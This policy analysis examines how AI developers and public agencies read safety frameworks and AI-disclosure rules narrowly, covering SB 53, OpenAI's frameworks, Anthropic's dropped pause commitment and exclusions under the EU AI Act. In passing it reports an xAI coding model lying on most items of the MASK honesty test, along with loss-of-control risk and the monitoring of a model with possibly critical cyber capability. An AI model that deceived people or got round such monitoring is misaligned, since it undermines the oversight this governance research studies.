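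Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure rules. In August OpenAI asked the legislature to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It is unusual for a company to ask for a wider category, although the incidents OpenAI proposed to cover were fairly specific: conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

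OpenAI had promised in February to make the disputed sentence clearer in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Instead, it next published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53. That document does not contain the disputed requirement and commits OpenAI more generally to "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, but a critic bringing the same complaint under SB 53 today would have a weaker text to rely on.

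### The risk tiers missing from later reports

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026, this time about OpenAI's newer framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, although the framework describes tiers from one to three. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and described the framework as an explanation of how its existing practices meet the law.

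The framework's wording partly supports each side. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it lists no tiers for manipulation. But it also says it records the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it identifies as the report SB 53 requires companies to publish. A reader could reasonably expect that report to include the tiers.

The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical almost identically to Tier 3, so readers can infer the missing tier. They can't do this for loss of control, because the older framework covers self-improvement but has no matching category. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", which might be a fair reason for not relying on them. But it could have published a provisional tier with a warning.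 Without one, the public can't tell whether OpenAI assessed this risk.

### Open revisions and new readings

A company can weaken a framework by changing the text or by reinterpreting it. Anyone can compare a published revision with the earlier version, but outsiders may notice a new interpretation only when the company releases a model without the expected safeguards.

| Date | Change | Type | Effect | Reason given |
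|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes its persuasion thresholds | Open revision | Looser | Persuasion needs wider solutions and does not fit its definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI makes nuclear weapons and some kinds of autonomy "research categories", without High or Critical thresholds | Open revision | Looser | Nuclear work involves classified information, and the autonomy risks need more study |
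| April 2025 | OpenAI sets out misalignment safeguards for internal use | Open revision | Stricter | Models are becoming more capable of acting by themselves |
| August 2025 | xAI does not apply its dishonesty limit to a coding model | New reading | Looser | The model was designed for coding |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Open revision | Stricter | People could misuse models to change beliefs in high-stakes settings |
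| February 2026 | OpenAI adds an autonomy condition to its misalignment safeguards | New reading | Looser | The wording was "ambiguous" |
| February 2026 | Google relies on earlier tests for its updated Deep Think | New reading, at least at first | Looser | It ran on a model that Google had already tested |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause development if it cannot meet its safety thresholds | Open revision | Looser | The commitment created pressure to underrate models, and competitors were not pausing |

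The blog AI Lab Watch reviewed OpenAI's 2025 revision in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The reviewer found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misalignment in internal use, but called the document "underspecified" because it rarely stated how much assurance safeguards had to provide. That omission left room for the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later.

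OpenAI removed persuasion when it revised its framework, arguing that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. The first version's Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the revision, argues that society could not cope with such a model, even with advance warning. Five months after the revision, Google DeepMind added a comparable category to its own framework, so two leading developers disagreed about whether frameworks should cover persuasion.

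The same revision allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. It must also announce the change, so the public would know when OpenAI had used this provision.

xAI's framework shows that a clear number does not prevent a narrow reading. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. Its explanation left the number alone and narrowed the set of models to which the number applied. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act by themselves, as coding models often do. A later xAI model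 came in at 49%, just inside the limit.

Google's framework has a softer trigger, calling for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The February update to Deep Think looks material on any ordinary reading. Google may have kept its promise by running the extra tests it later mentioned, but its first answer described its duty too narrowly.

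Anthropic's revision is the most informative about motives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but in the decision model such a slowdown is an extremely high cost of disclosure.

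Removing the pause may therefore have made Anthropic's capability assessments more honest, though it also weakened the company's promise. Gallagher is more critical and says Anthropic had already written a separate, thinner framework for SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. If that description is right, Anthropic has little reason to read its legal framework narrowly, because a higher tier commits it to little.

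Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report found that it was still uncertain how effective the companies' frameworks were, and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance with them.

### When developers assumed that a threshold had been reached

Developers have also chosen caution when unsure of a model's capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which it designed for models that could help people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was that capable, but it could not rule it out. OpenAI also acted cautiously when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, though this burdened users. The new monitoring system was tuned to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, and on deliberately difficult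 test cases only 37% of the user requests it flagged belonged in the restricted categories.

The clearest case is OpenAI's unreleased model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act by itself. Nobody outside the company could have known about the test results at that point, so OpenAI could easily have hidden a narrower reading of "Critical".

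The precautions delayed training and required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The Hugging Face attack was part of the reason, so the threshold was not the only cause.

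OpenAI did not quite do what a plain reading of its framework seems to require. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls, then released the model in early September. It can argue that the halt ended once it had specified those controls, or that failing to rule out the Critical level in August did not mean Astra had reached it. The framework contains no published standard for Critical safeguards that an outsider could use to check either argument.

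## Which rule designs resist narrowing

OpenAI published its narrow reading of its own framework on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics could dispute that reading immediately, but OpenAI had already acted on it. Exposing a narrow reading is therefore different from preventing or correcting it. Preventing it means getting the reporter to disclose a case it would otherwise have left out. Correcting it requires somebody with the authority to put the omitted case back in.

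Few rules are available for comparison. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government, but only three had mandatory lists of those uses and another ten had voluntary ones. Existing rules also differ in several ways at once, so most of the judgements below rest on a few cases.

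| Feature | Where it exists | What happened | Prevents? | Reveals? | Corrects? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption list | US federal inventory, EU AI Act | US agencies recorded 110 exclusions, but other uses left the top category without one | Unclear | Partly | No | Moderate on revealing, weak on preventing |
| Published reasons | US federal inventory, California's second inventory | Agencies gave reasons when they had to, often generic ones | Unclear | Yes | Rarely | Moderate |
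| Nil returns | US federal, California and New York City inventories | California's first survey produced only nil returns, some of them wrong | No | Only who replied | No | Moderate |
| Central review of nil returns | Apparently nowhere as a routine | Central offices reviewed positive entries instead | Untested | Untested | Untested | None |
| Matching with independent records | Car-crash reporting, some audits and journalism | Journalists and regulators found cases missing from official data | Unclear | Yes | Sometimes | Moderate, from single cases |
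| Numeric trigger | Compute thresholds | No documented undercounting, but developers' totals are mostly secret | Partly | Only if someone sees the figures | If a regulator can demand them | Weak |
| Independent auditors | Gujarat, New York City's hiring law | Gujarat's reports became more accurate, but missing reports stayed missing | Not shown | Within reports | Within reports | Strong on accuracy |
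| Penalties | Most of the laws | No known case of a fine changing a classification | Unclear | No | If imposed | Weak |
| Challenge by outsiders | EU AI Act, New York City's hiring law | New York's helpline misrouted most test complaints | Unclear | If outsiders know of the system | Untested | Weak |

### Whether a presumption list does more than count exclusions

A list of AI uses presumed to fall within a category should make exclusion harder, because an agency has to justify leaving a listed use out rather than including it. This effect is difficult to test because OMB's 2024 and 2025 memorandums both contained such a list, so there is no earlier period without one to compare.

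The best available evidence comes from Das and colleagues, who matched 2024 and 2025 entries for the same AI uses. Agencies had classified 272 of these uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and they labelled 228 of them high-impact in 2025. Of the other 44, they labelled 16 "presumed high-impact but not high-impact" and 28 simply "not high-impact". Nearly two-thirds of the uses that left the top category therefore had no recorded exclusion from the presumption. Some of the 28 may not have been on OMB's list, and some of the 2024 labels may have been too broad.

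Two parts of the Justice Department also reached different answers using the list. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

The federal list makes it possible to count some exclusions, but there is little sign that it does more. This is partly because its opening words repeat the "principal basis" test that agencies use to exclude uses from the category. If the list described uses plainly and set out the exceptions separately, agencies would at least have to claim a stated exception to exclude a listed use.

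### What happens when agencies must give reasons

Agencies give reasons when the rules require them. Under the rules for the 2025 data, as Das and colleagues describe them, an agency had to justify labeling a use "presumed but not high-impact", but not labeling it simply "not high-impact". Agencies gave a justification for 109 of the 110 uses with the first label. They gave a reason for only ten of the 28 uses that went straight from the top category to "not high-impact".

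The quality of the justifications was much lower. The 109 justifications contained only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which merely restated the definition, for all 32 of its entries. The other 77 justifications contained at least 68 distinct texts, so most of the copying was in that department's entries.

But an agency can write an original sentence and still give a poor reason. In several entries, the Energy Department stated that it had not determined the impact of a system still in development, which is a reason to wait rather than to exclude the system. Customs and Border Protection defended its facial matching for airline check-in by calling it optional for travellers, but that reveals little about what staff do with a match.

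A better form would ask factual questions about what the system produces, who sees the output, and how often that person departs from it. Das and colleagues also recommend requiring an explanation whenever a use enters or leaves a high-impact category, including whether the system, the criteria or the record changed. That would have covered the 18 uses that left the category without explanation, but not ICE's licence-plate tool, which kept its label but lost its risk answers when ICE called it a pilot again. Changes of stage therefore need an explanation too.

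### How the EU handles exclusions

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure for exclusions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III may conclude that the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

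- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the sensitive areas.

A system that profiles people cannot use this exception. Article 6(4) requires a provider that uses the exception to document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and to give the documentation to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database.

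The "preparatory task" condition is probably the easiest to stretch. A provider could say that software summarising medical records for a benefits office only prepares the file, although a careless summary might decide the claim. The profiling rule limits this argument, but the provider has to judge whether the summary amounts to profiling.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for excluded systems. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both reinstated it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July.

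The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but makes the entries less informative. It removes two items from the registration form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available.

Providers must still name the condition they rely on, so the public will know which exception a provider claimed but not why the provider thought it applied. Judging by the American justifications, many of the summaries would have been boilerplate, but some would have given critics something specific to test, as DHS's explanation of ELITE did.

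Even without explanations, the conditions that providers claim could, taken together, show authorities where to investigate, for example if most providers of hiring software claimed that it performs a preparatory task. The Commission must also delete a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection.

The missing list of countries may cause more trouble in practice. Article 80 lets national authorities use the database to choose which classifications to check, but the registration form alone will no longer show an official in Portugal which excluded systems are sold there.

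Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries for excluded systems in that section omit even the condition the provider claimed for the exclusion, so an authority would have to request the provider's full assessment to learn the basis for it.

If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, it must evaluate the provider's classification and, if the provider was wrong, order it to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority finds that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider with an arguable reading may face no fine for the original mistake if it then complies with the order. This protects honest providers, but in the decision model it also makes F close to zero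 for any provider that can keep its argument plausible.

The Act lets developers of the largest AI models, those above the compute threshold, argue that a model is harmless, but the Commission decides. The provider of a listed system, by contrast, decides for itself and may never hear from an authority. The Commission could hardly rule on every piece of hiring software in Europe, so the stricter procedure may work only for categories with few members.

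### When the EU duty starts

For systems in Annex III, the amending regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It does not postpone Section 5, which contains the registration duty in Article 49. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore says that Article 49 "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026.

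However, the duty to register an exclusion applies to a provider that has reached a conclusion under Article 6(3), and Article 6 is in Section 1. The most natural reading is that the duty has no practical effect until 2 December 2027, though a regulator or court could disagree.

Providers must register an excluded system before they place it on the market, which leaves another gap. A company that starts selling in November 2027 would have no obvious duty to register its exclusion afterwards. The Act generally applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. The database could therefore start almost empty even if every provider followed the law, so the first count would be a poor measure of how often providers use the exception.

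The Commission had to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft when the amendments appeared in July. Delay could help if the final version arrives well before December 2027, because providers would then have fewer honest doubts and national authorities would have a common standard for rejecting weak claims.

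### Matching inventories with contracts

Contracts are a useful independent record because an agency usually has to sign one before a company will supply software. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the federal AI inventory with contracts, and the two have become harder to match. Das and colleagues note that the 2024 form asked for the contract's identification number, while the 2025 form asks only for the vendor's name, which may match dozens of contracts for a vendor such as Palantir.

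Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that including a contract number or company name would help make the inventories a "fiscal accountability tool". Entries would also be easier to match across years if each AI use kept the same identifier. The 2025 file has 704 entries with no identifier.

Das and colleagues cite the closest attempt, by Emma Lurie and others, which compared the inventory with federal notices about systems that hold personal information and federal requests to collect information from the public. Systems were hard to track because they lacked lasting identifiers, entries differed in how much they covered, and the inventory appears only once a year.

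Suppose an agency's inventory lists 80 purchased AI systems. An auditor finds contracts for 50 systems, and 30 of them (60%) are in the inventory. If those 50 are typical, the agency has about 133 purchased systems (80 ÷ 0.6), and the inventory leaves out about 53. The auditor still has to ask why, because systems could be missing because they were pilots that began after the deadline, because someone overlooked them, or because the agency read the category narrowly.

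The estimate also depends heavily on which contracts the auditor can find. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), which draws on conversations with officials, identifies three gaps in procurement controls. Small purchases fall below the threshold for the usual checks, agencies can build AI themselves, and a contract that nobody thought was about AI can turn out to include it. In one example, AI set the order in which an agency handled claims, which nobody had considered when the purchase began.

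*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) cites research showing that public agencies often lack a clear view of the AI they buy. The people who compile inventories may therefore overlook the same systems that an auditor misses, which would make the estimate of 53 too low. A contract also doesn't prove that anyone used what the agency bought.

### Checking organisations that report nothing

Nil returns become much more useful when somebody checks a few of them. There is scattered evidence that such checks find omissions. GAO started its 2023 review from a list of agencies rather than a list of entries, so it found two agencies that had no inventory. New York's comptroller checked a nil return from the city's Department of Buildings and found that the department let private inspectors use AI. Neither review took a random sample, so they can't show how many nil returns are wrong.

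California would be a good place to try random checks, because 165 agencies reported no high-risk systems in its second survey. If 15 of them were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 15. If only five were wrong, the chance would fall to about 64%. A small sample can therefore reveal a widespread problem fairly reliably, but it may miss a rare one.

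If each visit took three working days, the sample would take 90 working days. An agency that filed a nil return would have an 18% chance of being checked, up from almost nothing. That might deter careless answers, but it would be less effective against narrow readings unless the auditor asked for a list of the systems that staff had considered and decided not to report. An agency that keeps no such list could give the auditor its software licences instead.

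The sample could also be weighted toward agencies where an auditor would learn more, such as tax offices and police forces rather than museums. A few visits should still be random so that no agency can count on being skipped.

### Auditors, penalties, complaints and employees

Independent auditors improve what they examine, so they could help with narrowing only if somebody also asked them to examine exclusions. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence for paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work, but it did not reduce the number of plants that claimed to be exempt. Under New York City's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and also decides whether it needs one.

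Fines have an effect only after someone finds the case a company left out and rejects its argument for excluding it. Tesla filed crash reports late despite the threat of large fines, though a data fault may have caused the delays.

Outsiders can complain to a national authority about possible breaches of the AI Act. The database should make these complaints more useful than those made in New York City, because complainants will be able to name the excluded system and the exception claimed. The developer of a large model can ask the Commission to reassess the model's designation after six months, but the Act gives the public no right to have an unlisted model assessed.

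Employees are better placed than outsiders to know what their organisation left out, but there seems to be no public case of a whistleblower exposing a narrow classification under these rules. That is weak evidence against whistleblower channels, because California's protections for AI developers' staff date only from January 2026 and officials may keep reports confidential. A more basic problem is that these protections require a reasonable belief that the company broke the law or created a serious danger. An engineer who thinks the company's reading is arguable but too narrow may not feel safe relying on them. A channel that explicitly accepted disagreements about classification would help.

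### What the safeguards cost

Writing reasons for each classification need not take much time. The 2025 federal inventory has about 3,056 uses outside both the high-impact and the "presumed but not" groups. At ten minutes each, explaining all of them would take about 64 working days in total. Reading the explanations is the larger problem, since most would concern tools that nobody suspects of being high-impact. Requiring reasons only when a use falls in a listed area, or when its classification changes, would leave far fewer to read.

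Companies worry more about secrecy. In Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*, the US Chamber of Commerce argues that the government should not request specific training data for models it buys. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, accepts the need for some transparency but is wary of burdensome requirements. These are reasonable objections to some kinds of disclosure, but they have little force against requiring a sentence that explains what a system's output is and who uses it.

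Security is a better reason for withholding details, particularly when a description would help someone evade a fraud check. But the EU could still publish the number of police and border systems that providers have excluded, without naming any of them.

### Rewriting a definition

An invented housing agency shows how a small change in wording can affect disclosure. Its rule begins:

> An agency must list an AI system if its output is the **main basis** for a decision that **significantly affects a person**.

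The redraft replaces the words in bold:

> An agency must list an AI system if staff can see its output, or software acts on it, before the agency decides on a person's tenancy, rent, repairs or eviction.

| System | Original, read narrowly | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rejects applications by itself | Listed | Listed |
| Score that ranks applicants for staff to review | Not listed | Listed |
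| Summary of a tenant's file for an eviction meeting | Not listed | Listed |
| Model that suggests which repair requests to handle first | Not listed | Listed |
| Spell-checker used on case notes | Not listed | Listed |
| Face recognition that bars visitors from a building | Listed | Not listed |

An auditor can check what appears on an official's screen before a decision much more easily than what the official relied on most. But the redraft includes the spell-checker, which hardly anyone needs to know about, and leaves out the face recognition system, because barring a visitor is not one of the four named decisions. The agency could report ordinary office tools together on one line and keep the original sentence as a second ground for listing a system.

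With those repairs, an agency that reads the rule narrowly would list five systems instead of two, plus the line for office tools. At half a day per entry, the three additional systems would take a day and a half. If every listed system also needed a 15-day impact assessment, those three would take another 45 days, and the agency would have a strong reason to argue that its summary was not really AI. The broad definition is therefore practical if it requires only a short public entry and a narrower test decides which systems need an assessment. The agency could still read that test narrowly, but any system it excused would be on the list for others to ask about.
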